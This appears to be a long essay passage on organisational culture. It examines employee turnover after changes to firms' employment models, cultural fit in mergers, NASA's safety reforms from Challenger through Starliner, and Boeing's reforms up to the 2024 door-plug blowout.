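The two changes often come together. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that 57 per cent of the firms still run by a founder had kept the original model in full, compared with 23 per cent of those run by someone else. They studied resignations, using yearly figures from about 100 of the firms for 1991 to 1995. Turnover averaged 13 per cent a year and rose with each of the model's three points that had changed. Once they allowed for these changes, a new chief executive made no clear difference to turnover.

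Their estimate of the effect is probably too low. They modelled the square root of turnover, then squared the difference between the predictions for stable firms and for firms that had changed on all three points, which gave about four percentage points. They should have squared each prediction before subtracting. On their simplest equation, that gives turnover of about 7 per cent for a stable firm and 21 per cent for one that had changed on all three points, a gap of 14 percentage points.

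The extra departures seemed concentrated among the longest-serving employees, a pattern Baron and colleagues call "old guard disenchantment". This connects the leadership and staff explanations, because a successor who changes the terms of employment may also drive out the people who would have taught newcomers the old habits.

Firms may change their employment model because they are already in trouble, which would make the change look more harmful than it is. Hannan and colleagues measured the changes before the failures and found that only industry, revenue and age predicted a change, but they couldn't assign the changes at random. Some of the results also look too large. A firm that grew 5 per cent a month faster than its rival would be worth 5.8 times as much after three years, which is hard to credit to employment practices alone. No commitment firm failed, but there were at most 11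 of them, and at the sample's overall failure rate, 11 firms would all survive by chance about one time in nine.

### Larger samples of mergers

Mergers disappoint on average. Weber and Camerer cite work by David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer, who compared acquired lines of business with similar ones that had not changed hands. Operating income in the acquired lines averaged 11.5 per cent of assets before the takeover, and the merger lowered it by three percentage points. The study didn't measure culture, so the loss could equally have come from overpaying managers, distraction or bad strategy.

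Studies that do measure culture have trouble avoiding bias. Researchers often ask employees after a merger how similar the two firms used to be, and people whose merger went well may remember more similarity. The unhappiest employees have often left by then. Published case studies have a different bias, because writers prefer spectacular successes and failures.

The most useful summary is still Günter Stahl and Andreas Voigt's meta-analysis, *Do Cultural Differences Matter in Mergers and Acquisitions?* (2008), which pooled 46 studies covering 10,710 deals. Cultural differences affected how well people integrated, how much the firms gained from combining and what shareholders earned, but in different and sometimes opposite directions. The effects also depended on how closely related the businesses were, so a difference in culture alone would not have predicted much about the result.

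Cross-border deals allow larger samples because researchers can use existing surveys of national values. In *Lost in Translation*, Ahern, Daminelli and Fracassi adapted an economic model in which distance reduces trade between countries, adding differences in values such as trust and individualism. They found fewer mergers between culturally distant countries, and smaller gains in share value when those mergers were announced. But share prices on announcement reflect investors' expectations, and two engineering companies in the same city can differ more in their habits than two in different countries.

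Executives are much surer than the researchers that culture matters. For *Corporate Culture* (2022), John Graham and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,348 North American firms. More than half put culture among the top three influences on their firm's value, and 92 per cent thought that improving it would make the firm worth more. Only 16 per cent thought their own culture was where it should be. Managing culture is part of these executives' job, so their answers are better evidence of their concerns than of culture's effects.

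The evidence on departures is firmer, because government records show who left. Kim (2020) used US Census data to compare workers who joined a company when it bought their technology start-up with the company's regular hires. About a third of the acquired workers left within a year, against about 12 per cent of the regular hires. Kim argues that this is because regular hires chose their new employer, while most acquired workers had no say in the sale. Departures were higher where the two organisations matched badly, and companies that bought many start-ups seemed to get better at keeping people.

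### Absorbing a unit or leaving it separate

A buyer therefore has to decide whether to absorb the acquired unit, giving it the buyer's managers, procedures and computer systems, or leave it separate with its own. Phanish Puranam and Kannan Srikanth, in *What They Know vs. What They Do* (2007), examined this choice in purchases of small technology firms. Absorption helped the buyer use what the acquired firm already knew, such as existing patents, in its own products, but made the acquired firm less productive as a source of new inventions. Experienced buyers seemed better at limiting that damage.

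The experiments with laboratory firms offer a possible reason why both results could hold. People who work together every day have to develop a common language, which lets them share knowledge. Everyone works more slowly while learning it, and some of what the smaller group knew may never enter the new language. Scientists can also lose standing, since one whom everyone used to consult may be unknown to most colleagues in the new laboratory. In the drug industry, Srikanth Paruchuri and colleagues found that integration reduced the output of acquired companies' scientists, especially those who had lost the most standing.

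Keeping an acquired unit separate also has drawbacks. The buyer pays for two sets of managers and learns less from the unit, and a unit that is left alone will keep its bad habits along with its good ones. The crew of Snorre A, for example, wanted to be left alone but knew things about the well that the planners ashore missed.

How soon two merged groups need common standards depends on how closely their work has to fit together. A unit that designs a complete product can keep its own rules for years, but two teams building halves of the same aircraft need common standards almost at once. For teams in that position, a consultant suggested to Weber and Camerer that the buyer start by giving people from both firms a new task, on which neither side's old shorthand is much use. Weber and Camerer noted that an experiment could easily test this. An unsure buyer is probably safer keeping the unit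 separate at first, because it can absorb the unit later but can't easily bring back engineers who resign if it does so too soon.

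## Whether reforms outlast the disasters that prompted them: NASA from Challenger to Starliner

The US nuclear navy gave its engineers formal authority along with steady money, carefully chosen colleagues and directors who stay for eight years, so its record can't show how much the authority would achieve alone. NASA comes closer to a test because its budgets, staff and administrators kept changing after it rewrote its rules, first when it lost a space shuttle crew in 1986 and again when it lost another in 2003. In 2024 it had to decide whether two astronauts should come home in a Boeing capsule whose thrusters had failed.

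NASA's history also helps test the sceptics' complaint that investigators find cultural faults only with hindsight. Engineers had put their worries in writing before both shuttle disasters, and nobody was hurt on Starliner's 2024 crewed flight.

### The O-rings and the launch decision

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of thin rubber O-rings. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the rings into the gap within a fraction of a second, but cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly.

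The joint had given trouble for years:

- In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned nearly a fifth of the way through a primary ring.
- In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, because tests had shown that the joint opened slightly under pressure. A single failure could now destroy the shuttle. NASA waived its requirement for a backup three months later.
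- In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, soot got past primary rings. The joints were at about 53°F (12°C).
- In April 1985 a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas damaged the backup too. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, responded with a formal constraint on further launches. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for every flight that followed.

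That July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a memo that the company risked losing a crew unless it made the joint its first priority.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the launch site was well below freezing. In a teleconference with Marshall, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F or warmer, because they had no flight experience below that. Mulloy asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Another Marshall manager said that the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

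Thiokol asked for a few minutes in private and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, kept objecting. A senior vice-president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers in the room then voted to launch without polling the engineers. Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the new recommendation, so an executive in Utah signed it. Marshall's managers did not tell the officials in charge of the launch about any of this. No safety engineer took part in the teleconference because nobody thought to invite one.

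The engineers had also argued their case badly. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings. One of these flights had launched with joints at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The link between temperature and damage is clearer when the undamaged flights are included. NASA had recovered boosters from 23 earlier flights. All four with joints below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. The data were available that night, but nobody had organized them this way.

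### How an accepted anomaly becomes the baseline

Diane Vaughan began her study expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident, she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. She found the same sequence again and again in the booster records:

1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, such as a burned ring.
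2. They formally acknowledge that the risk is higher than they had thought.
3. They test and analyse the problem.
4. They formally accept the risk, with reasons.
5. The shuttle flies and returns.

The next time, engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed no burning. Tests showed that a ring could lose more material than any flight had burned away and still seal, so the 1981 damage appeared to leave a margin. When later damage was a little worse, they still had some margin. Each step was small and documented, and people higher up saw only a summary that said the risk was acceptable.

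Vaughan explained the teleconference in the same way. Managers at Marshall customarily demanded numbers, and Thiokol's engineers felt strongly that cold rubber was a problem but had weak charts to support them. The engineers had also signed the earlier decisions to fly. On her account, the managers rejected an argument that seemed poor by their usual standards.

The main objection is that this lets the managers off too lightly. Boisjoly argued that they knew the danger and overrode the people who understood it best. By 1985 some engineers had clearly stopped regarding the damage as normal. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. They had also required the engineers to show that night that the launch was unsafe, when a contractor normally had to show that it was safe.

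Vaughan's explanation seems right for the first few years but incomplete for the last one. Gradual acceptance explains how the joint stayed in service until 1985, but not why managers excluded the engineers from the vote or kept the dispute from the officials in charge of the launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to the supposed margin. He argued that the designers had never meant the rings to burn, so burning was a sign that something was wrong and could not be the basis for calculating safety.

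### What lasted after 1986

The commission made nine recommendations, and NASA acted on most of them before the shuttle flew again in September 1988. The recommendations had quite different histories after that.

| Reform after Challenger | What became of it |
|---|---|
| New booster joint with a third O-ring and heaters | Lasted: the boosters did not fail on any of the 110 remaining missions |
| No more commercial satellites on the shuttle | Lasted, though building the space station later created new deadlines |
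| Safety office at headquarters, under a senior official | Survived, but shuttle managers and NASA's centres still paid for most of the safety staff |
| Shuttle managers report to headquarters, not to a centre | NASA moved control back to the Johnson Space Center in 1996 |
| Fresh review of every critical part and waiver | Waivers remained common: the Columbia board counted 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical items with one |

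The hardware changes lasted better than the organisational ones. Once NASA had built the new joint, nobody had to defend it at each budget meeting, whereas a safety office needs staff and money every year.

The shuttle budget shrank in the 1990s, losing about 40 per cent of its buying power over roughly a decade. The programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. Daniel Goldin, who became administrator in 1992, wanted missions to be "faster, better, cheaper". In 1995 a review panel called the shuttle a mature and reliable system and recommended giving most of its operations to a single contractor. The next year NASA gave them to a joint venture of Rockwell International and Lockheed Martin. Government engineers who had directed the work now mostly monitored it, much as their counterparts in military space programmes did.

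In July 1999 a wiring fault shut down two engine-control computers seconds after a launch, and backups took over. An independent team reported in March 2000 that cost-cutting had eroded the programme's precautions, and warned against accepting a risk only because earlier flights had survived it. NASA stopped the staff cuts and began to hire. The decline was therefore not continuous, and the agency could still respond to criticism, but it did not give the safety office the independence it had lacked from the start.

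### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam weighing about 1.7 pounds broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The wing failed on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's handling of foam loss repeated its handling of the O-rings in several respects. The design rules required that nothing fall off the tank and hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, because damaged heat tiles took time to repair but had never killed a crew. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank dented a booster. Managers did not class the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before the next launch, and they let two more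 flights go ahead.

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers tried to estimate the damage with a program calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller. They asked three times for pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. The chair of the mission management team cancelled one request after finding nobody who would claim a formal requirement for it, but she had not asked the engineers who wanted the pictures. The engineers needed evidence of serious damage to get the pictures, and only the pictures could have provided it. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email reminding colleagues of NASA's posters urging people to speak up if something was unsafe, but he never sent it to the managers.

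Asking would have taken little effort. NASA later concluded in an analysis for the board that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but possible if managers had known about the hole within the first week.

The schedule mattered too. Headquarters had promised to finish the American core of the space station by 19 February 2004, and it sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

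The board concluded that NASA had repeated the organisational failures of 1986. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and helped with its comparison of the two accidents, so the finding is not independent support for her theory. But the underlying facts don't depend on her. Engineers made a request, managers knew or could easily have learned the reason for it, and the rules gave the engineers no way to insist.

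### The authority the board wanted and the one NASA built

The board, chaired by retired admiral Harold Gehman, drew on the Navy's reactor and submarine-safety programmes when it recommended an independent technical authority. Engineers outside the shuttle programme would be responsible for its technical requirements, decide on every waiver and determine what counted as an anomaly. They would also verify for themselves that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay them, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

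NASA's first version, in 2004, came fairly close. The chief engineer at headquarters held the authority and delegated it to named specialists. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, soon replaced this with three lines of technical authority, for engineering, safety, and health, which NASA still uses in outline. The engineering line runs through the directors of NASA's centres and their engineering departments.

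The change had a sensible purpose, because a few specialists could not know every system and centre engineers could. But centre directors depend on programmes for much of their work. Programme managers also kept the power to accept a risk if the technical authorities agreed. If the two sides disagree, the dispute goes up both chains of command, and the manager may proceed in the meantime after informing the people above. In the Navy's submarine programme, by contrast, an objection stops the work.

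NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, at its Langley centre in Virginia. It employs a small core of senior specialists, borrows others from across the agency, and runs its own tests and analyses with money from headquarters. Any employee can ask it to look at a problem, which gives engineers what Rocha lacked, a way to raise a technical worry without going through their own managers. It has completed more than a thousand assessments, but programme managers remain free to reject its advice.

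The reforms made after Columbia faced no comparable test before the shuttle retired in 2011, because managers who remembered the accident were still in charge and had each shuttle inspected in orbit.

### Starliner's thrusters

NASA then stopped owning the vehicles that carried its crews and began buying rides. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing, for $4.2 billion, and SpaceX, for $2.6 billion. It wanted two different vehicles so that a fault in one would not cut off its access to the space station, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX's Crew Dragon has carried astronauts since 2020. Boeing's Starliner fell behind, and by 2025 Boeing had absorbed more than $2 billion in extra costs.

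Some of Starliner's small manoeuvring thrusters failed on every flight. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), a clock error on an uncrewed test in December 2019 made the capsule fire its thrusters far too much, and ten of them failed. In 2021, 13 of 24 valves stuck before a second attempt. The second flight, in May 2022, lost three thrusters. Investigators tended to stop at the immediate cause, and some of their diagnoses were wrong.

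Ground tests before the first flight had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted this risk for the first crewed flight without resolving it. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the agency had in effect mischaracterised the risk's severity. Vaughan's five steps fit these events closely, except that the analysis in step three was poorer than it had been for the O-rings.

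Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on 5 June 2024 for a planned flight of eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and Starliner could no longer move forward. Controllers and crew recovered four of them and docked. Investigators thought docking was the right choice because backing away could have been more dangerous. The thrusters probably failed because oxidiser partly turned to vapour, and because Teflon seals bulged inside the valves and restricted the flow (SpaceQ, 2026). Seven of the eight helium lines that pressurise the propulsion system also leaked.

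Over the summer, NASA and Boeing tested thrusters on the ground in New Mexico and argued about what the results meant. In late August NASA decided to bring Starliner home without its crew. It landed safely in September, but a thruster in the crew module failed on the way down. One more failure in the same axis would have killed anyone aboard. Wilmore and Williams came home on a Crew Dragon in March 2025, after 286 days in space.

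### What the investigators found

NASA chartered an independent team in February 2025. The team interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers, and finished in November. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December, released the report on 19 February 2026 with 61 recommendations. Isaacman had flown twice on SpaceX's capsule and could blame his predecessors freely, so his harsher remarks deserve some caution, but the team had finished its work before he arrived.

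All three root causes in the report are organisational:

- **Contracting.** NASA took a hands-off approach from the start and never gathered enough knowledge of the spacecraft to accept it with confidence. Isaacman called this a "limited-touch" posture.
- **Boeing's engineering.** The company did not integrate the design properly or supervise its subcontractors well enough, so the thrusters operated outside their qualified range. The propulsion system also lacked a required level of backup for leaving orbit. That flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.
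- **Advocacy.** NASA's Commercial Crew Program wanted two successful companies and accepted more risk to get them. Witnesses commonly believed that its managers could succeed only if Starliner flew.

SpaceX built Crew Dragon under the same kind of contract, so light supervision cannot be the whole explanation. NASA scrutinised SpaceX more closely than Boeing. Steve Stich, who ran the programme, acknowledged in 2020 that people naturally spend more time on a company with newer methods. If so, Boeing received less scrutiny than it needed because of its reputation. But SpaceX also tested more hardware and had flown the capsule's cargo predecessor for years, so the comparison does not show that scrutiny made the difference.

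The programme was also within six months of a planned launch date for 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight. Engineers have little reason to start a year-long redesign when a launch is always a few months away.

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reprints the main passage of the findings on dissent in the summer of 2024. Programme and Boeing leaders kept signalling that they were ready to bring the crew back on Starliner, and many colleagues took this to mean that they had already decided. Technical authorities, flight controllers and station managers felt that the programme undervalued or ignored their advice. One person asked why anyone should bother objecting when the man in charge was "driving in one direction". Others described yelling in meetings. Some thought they had to prove that Starliner was unsafe, the same burden that Thiokol's engineers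 faced in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003.

These are recollections by people who had been in a bitter dispute, and the losing side tells the story differently. But the team heard similar complaints, unprompted, from several parts of NASA. It also reported that matters improved late in the mission, after Boeing changed some of its people, so its account was not entirely negative.

### The late classification

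NASA's highest category of accident, a Type A mishap, covers any event that costs $2 million or more, destroys a crewed vehicle or sends a spacecraft unexpectedly out of control. Starliner lost control on 6 June 2024 and cost about $200 million more than planned. NASA did not declare a Type A mishap until February 2026, 20 months later. Isaacman said the delay was partly due to concern for the programme's reputation.

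If NASA had declared the Starliner incident a mishap, or the lesser "high-visibility close call", its safety office would have been responsible for the investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Because NASA declared neither, the Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said it had also been unclear for far too long who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions. The panel, which Congress created in 1968 after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts, advises NASA and Congress.

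NASA declared a close call after Starliner's uncrewed flight in 2019, so it was stricter about an empty capsule than about the one that carried two people in 2024. The Columbia board had wanted independent engineers to decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA's system differed, and the difference did harm in 2024 because people with a stake in that decision could leave it unmade.

### The people behind the authority

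Engineers with a right to object still need enough knowledge to recognize when they should. The safety panel had been worried for some time about service contracts. Safety+Health's *NASA advisory panel looks at contractor safety, Mars mission risks* explains that under these contracts, NASA buys a result instead of overseeing how a contractor develops and builds the equipment. An agency that works this way for ten years trains fewer people who could challenge a thruster test.

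The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's annual report for 2025, which NASA announced in February 2026, treated workforce, acquisition, technical authority and budgets as connected problems. The panel asked NASA to reconsider how it buys human spaceflight and to require that mishaps be declared promptly. In July 2025, NASA had said that losing nearly 4,000 employees would leave it with about 14,000 civil servants.

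The most detailed account of the losses covers the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which builds and runs scientific spacecraft. Congress, worried about the cuts, ordered the National Academies to assess the centre. *National Academies: NASA Goddard Needs A Vision, Trust Restored* (Smith, 2026) reports the results, published on 4 December 2026. In 2025, 841 NASA employees, 40 per cent of the total, left the main campus. The safety and mission assurance office lost 48 per cent. At the same time, Goddard was emptying and reassigning buildings, and it moved more than 300 laboratories and technical spaces.

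The committee also found that staff feared reprisal and felt managers no longer welcomed bad news, although there was no evidence of actual reprisals. People who have just watched two-fifths of their colleagues leave may well be too afraid to report problems even if no one has threatened them. Goddard did not run Starliner, and its staff losses came a year after the capsule's return, so they can't explain what happened in 2024. They do show how quickly a safety office can lose experience while its formal powers stay the same.

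Isaacman has promised to reverse part of this. On 6 February 2026 he ordered a plan to restore NASA's "core competencies" and reduce its reliance on outsourced engineering, including by turning contractors into civil servants. He also said the agency's engineering had lost "muscle memory". Converting contractors could work faster than hiring graduates, since many contractors already know the equipment. But it adds to NASA's knowledge only if they gain work and standing they did not have before. If they keep doing the same jobs, the number of people in the country who understand the equipment does not change.

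A week after releasing the report, NASA replaced the heads of its space operations directorate and the Commercial Crew Program with their deputies, as *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced* describes. Deputies know the work, but they come from the same organisation, so their appointment is weak evidence about whether its habits will change.

More encouragingly, NASA turned Artemis III, planned as a Moon landing with astronauts, into a test in Earth orbit after its safety panel criticised how much the mission attempted at once. In October 2026 the panel praised Isaacman's changes, according to Smith's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). It was also preparing to recommend that he re-examine Artemis IV, now the first landing. NASA plans to fly that mission in 2028, and Isaacman wants a landing before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.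 The lander has to complete only one uncrewed landing test and does not have to show that it can take off again and return to lunar orbit.

NASA has also slowed Starliner down. In February it hoped to fly a crew by the end of 2026. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) reports that by September NASA planned an uncrewed flight in December or January and a crewed one in mid-2028, with new valves and redesigned seals. But SpaceX intends to retire Crew Dragon eventually, and NASA officials now cite this as a reason to certify Starliner. The wish for a second company, which investigators named as a root cause, has grown stronger since 2024.

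### What technical authority did in 2024

Technical authority existed throughout the Starliner programme, and NASA's rules required its holders to agree before the agency accepted a risk to a crew. So before the launch they either agreed to fly with thrusters that had failed twice, or objected and were overruled. Both possibilities are discouraging, but the first seems more likely, because NASA had approved exceptions to its own requirements for years and knew too little about Boeing's design to argue with confidence. The holders of technical authority had to rely on Boeing's data, whereas Rickover's engineers were trained to avoid depending on a contractor in this way.

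Once the capsule had docked, the authorities did better. They kept objecting when the programme wanted to bring the crew home on Starliner, and their objections reached people who could act on them. The investigators wrote that it took "governance intervention", meaning that somebody above the programme had to step in, to get more analysis before the final decision. In the Columbia case, nobody above the programme heard the engineers' request until after the accident. In 2024 the engineers got weeks of ground tests, and NASA's most senior officials made the decision.

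Boeing had argued that Starliner was safe enough to carry its crew home, and the capsule did land safely without them. The landing is weak evidence that Boeing was right, because a capsule with a one in ten chance of killing its crew would still land safely nine times in ten. NASA could not predict how the thrusters would behave, and it had another way to bring the crew home. Given what people knew in August 2024, returning Starliner empty was the right decision, and it should count as a success for the people who held out for it.

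The success is harder to credit to technical authority alone, because the safe choice was unusually easy. A delay in 1986 would have disrupted a tight launch schedule, and a rescue in 2003 would have meant rushing to launch another shuttle with the same foam problem. In 2024 the astronauts could wait on the station, and SpaceX could bring them home if NASA left two seats empty on the company's next flight. NASA had that option because of its policy of having two companies, although the same policy had pushed managers towards accepting too much risk.

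So the Starliner case doesn't show whether the objectors would have won if the crew had had no other way home. The minutes of the reviews before the June 2024 launch would help if they record which technical authorities agreed to fly and whether any refused. Artemis IV may be a harder test because no second vehicle will be waiting on the lunar surface, so engineers who doubt the lander will have to stop the mission before it lands.

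## Whether a damaged culture can be repaired: Boeing since 2020

NASA's reforms wore away over years as budgets shrank and people left. Boeing's reforms after the two 737 MAX crashes failed a serious test much sooner, before they had fully reached the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX because Boeing had left out four bolts. The company has since changed its chief executive, bought back a major supplier and worked under an FAA limit on production. These changes overlap, so it is hard to say how much each achieved, but some of the dates help separate their effects.

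### What Boeing changed after the crashes

Boeing made most of its structural changes between 2019 and 2022:

- The board set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. It also gave itself the power to take back bonuses from executives whose negligent supervision compromised safety.
- All engineers now report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.
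- A chief aerospace safety officer, a post created in 2021, reports to the chief engineer.
- The employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, more than 1,000 people, moved into a unit separate from the design engineers. In 2022 they got an ombudsperson.
- An online portal called Speak Up takes confidential reports.
- A safety management system is meant to find hazards, judge the risks, and check whether the remedies worked.

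The last of these took a long time. Boeing told the FAA in 2009 that it expected only small benefits from such a system. It promised to adopt one in a 2015 settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses, and started running it in June 2021.

On paper, this is close to what someone who believes in formal authority would recommend. The new reporting lines matter most, because they are meant to stop an engineer's pay and promotion from depending on a manager responsible for delivering aircraft. But Boeing's chief engineer has far less legal protection than the director of Naval Reactors, and a later chief executive could reverse the change. The bonuses were also less impressive than the committee, since product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of the annual incentive award for 2022.

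### What the expert panel found

Congress ordered an outside review in 2020. The panel, with members from NASA, the FAA and industry, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

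The panel's main finding was a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else. Managers described a "safety journey", but many employees could not explain what the safety culture effort was for. The documents seemed written to satisfy regulators and kept changing. Boeing logged one revision of its main safety manual only as "Major Rewrite".

Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report problems to their manager. That could work well, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved these reports. A manager who set someone's pay might also have to investigate that person's report.

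The new structure had reduced the opportunities to interfere with the staff who certify aircraft, but a manager could still retaliate against them through salary decisions or the rankings that determine who is laid off first. Some engineers in this group had hardly met their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether the protections worked, but Boeing supplied none.

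The panel did find that Boeing's safety training had become more practical each year, and that a scheme that taught volunteers to explain the safety system to their work groups seemed to help. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

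This is good evidence that the reforms had not reached much of the workforce. It is weaker evidence about whether the culture had improved, because nobody had asked the same questions in 2018 and the panel did not examine another manufacturer. Some interviewees also said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them first, which may have made them more guarded.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug came off its left side. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an exit the airline doesn't need. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. The two seats nearest the hole were empty.

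The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), reconstructs what happened in the factory. Spirit AeroSystems, which built 737 fuselages in Wichita, Kansas, had delivered this aircraft's fuselage to Boeing's plant in Renton, near Seattle, with five damaged rivets beside the plug. On 6 September 2023 a mechanic working for Spirit recorded that he had replaced them. Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The two companies took another 12 days to agree on the repair and arrange access, while the aircraft moved down the line and other workers fitted its interior. Boeing tracked the problem in a log that Spirit's staff could not see.

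On 17 September someone noted in that log that any removal would first need a written record. A removal record shows later workers that finished work has been undone and lists the checks that must follow. The next morning someone opened the plug without creating one. The employee who usually did this job, who had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors, was on leave. Investigators interviewed four other members of the door team, all of whom had less than two years' experience with these doors and had never opened a plug.

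Somebody closed the door plug on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph sent at about 6.39 pm shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day an inspector approved the rivet work based on the paperwork. By then wall panels covered the plug, and without a removal record she had no reason to ask about bolts. The plug gradually moved upwards over about three months of flights. Any one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout, according to Michigan Public (2025).

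The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. The instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than guidance on when it applied. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years, and it had been involved in 16 compliance cases since 2018. The company's remedies included a dozen alerts to staff in four years, many of which reminded them of the paperwork rules. The FAA accepted every remedy. Its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023, but cited this instruction in none of them. The agency normally destroyed its enforcement records after five years, which made an old problem harder to recognise.

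Boeing's loss of know-how made all this worse. One executive estimated that the share of the 737 workforce with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to between 25 and 30 per cent. Boeing lost many experienced workers in the production cuts after the crashes and during the pandemic, then hired people who had never worked in manufacturing. It did not assess how these changes would affect quality.

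### How far the accident tests the reforms

Most of the early reforms were about design, whereas the missing bolts were a production failure. Boeing had not finished introducing its safety management system on the 737 line and was aiming to finish in 2025. None of the 15 production staff and contractors whom the NTSB questioned could say what the system was. The accident therefore shows that Boeing was slow to bring the reforms to the factory, despite Ed Pierson's warning in 2018, but it doesn't show that they fail where people use them.

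The new system had detected the hazard. Boeing opened a formal risk review of part removals in June 2023, three months before the plug was opened, but had not completed it when the accident happened. I think this shows modest progress in noticing a problem but no progress in fixing it quickly.

Inspectors later examined the plugs on 169 other MAX 9s and found the bolts in place on all of them. Missing bolts were therefore rare, but the inspections are weak evidence of how often workers skipped removal records, because most of those plugs had probably never been opened in the factory. Boeing's records list only 24 openings at Renton since 2018, on 15 aircraft, and that count excludes any that workers didn't record.

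Unlike in the MCAS case, there is no sign that anyone knew of the hazard and kept quiet. Most of the production staff interviewed were comfortable taking a problem to their manager, and none reported pressure to do work beyond their abilities. But nobody has since said who opened or closed the plug, and a door team leader told investigators he felt exposed to reprisals as the company looked for those involved.

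Boeing's later changes were better than its earlier reminders. New members of the door team must now watch each task, do it with help, and then do it under supervision ten times. Workers must finish certain jobs before a 737 moves to the next position on the line, unless managers assess the risk and plan how to deal with it. Boeing and Spirit also redesigned the plug, adding devices that stop workers from fitting the wall panel over an unsecured plug. The redesign, like the shuttle's new booster joint, should survive a change of management.

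### Repair under Ortberg

Kelly Ortberg, an engineer who had run the aircraft electronics maker Rockwell Collins, became chief executive in August 2024. He came from outside Boeing, and Schein would have expected such an outsider to struggle. Ortberg based himself in Seattle, near the airliner factories, although the official headquarters stayed in Virginia. His choice had practical as well as symbolic value, because the expert panel had listed moving the headquarters among the decisions that weakened Boeing's once excellent group of specialists in how pilots use a cockpit.

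Admirers give Ortberg much of the credit for what followed. *Como o novo CEO da Boeing tirou empresa da crise de acidentes* (Tully, 2026) credits him with operational discipline, a focus on engineering and a change of culture. Ortberg sees a cultural turnaround gaining strength, according to Aviation Week's *Why Boeing’s CEO Sees The Next Narrowbody 'Moving To The Right'*. But Boeing gave the FAA its plan for improving quality in May 2024 and agreed to buy Spirit on 1 July, both before he arrived. He deserves credit for carrying out these decisions, which is often harder than making them, but he did not make them.

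Boeing sold the Wichita plant in 2005, and an investment firm turned it into Spirit. The repurchase, for about $4.7 billion in shares plus Spirit's debts, closed in December 2025, and Airbus took over the operations that supplied its own aircraft. Hart-Smith's warning about outsourcing fits the rivet dispute well. Two companies with separate staff and records spent most of two weeks on five rivets, and the delay forced workers to open a plug on an aircraft already far along the assembly line. With a single owner, everyone can at least use the same log. But Boeing's own factory lost track of the bolts, and the purchase is also a merger, with thousands of people to integrate.

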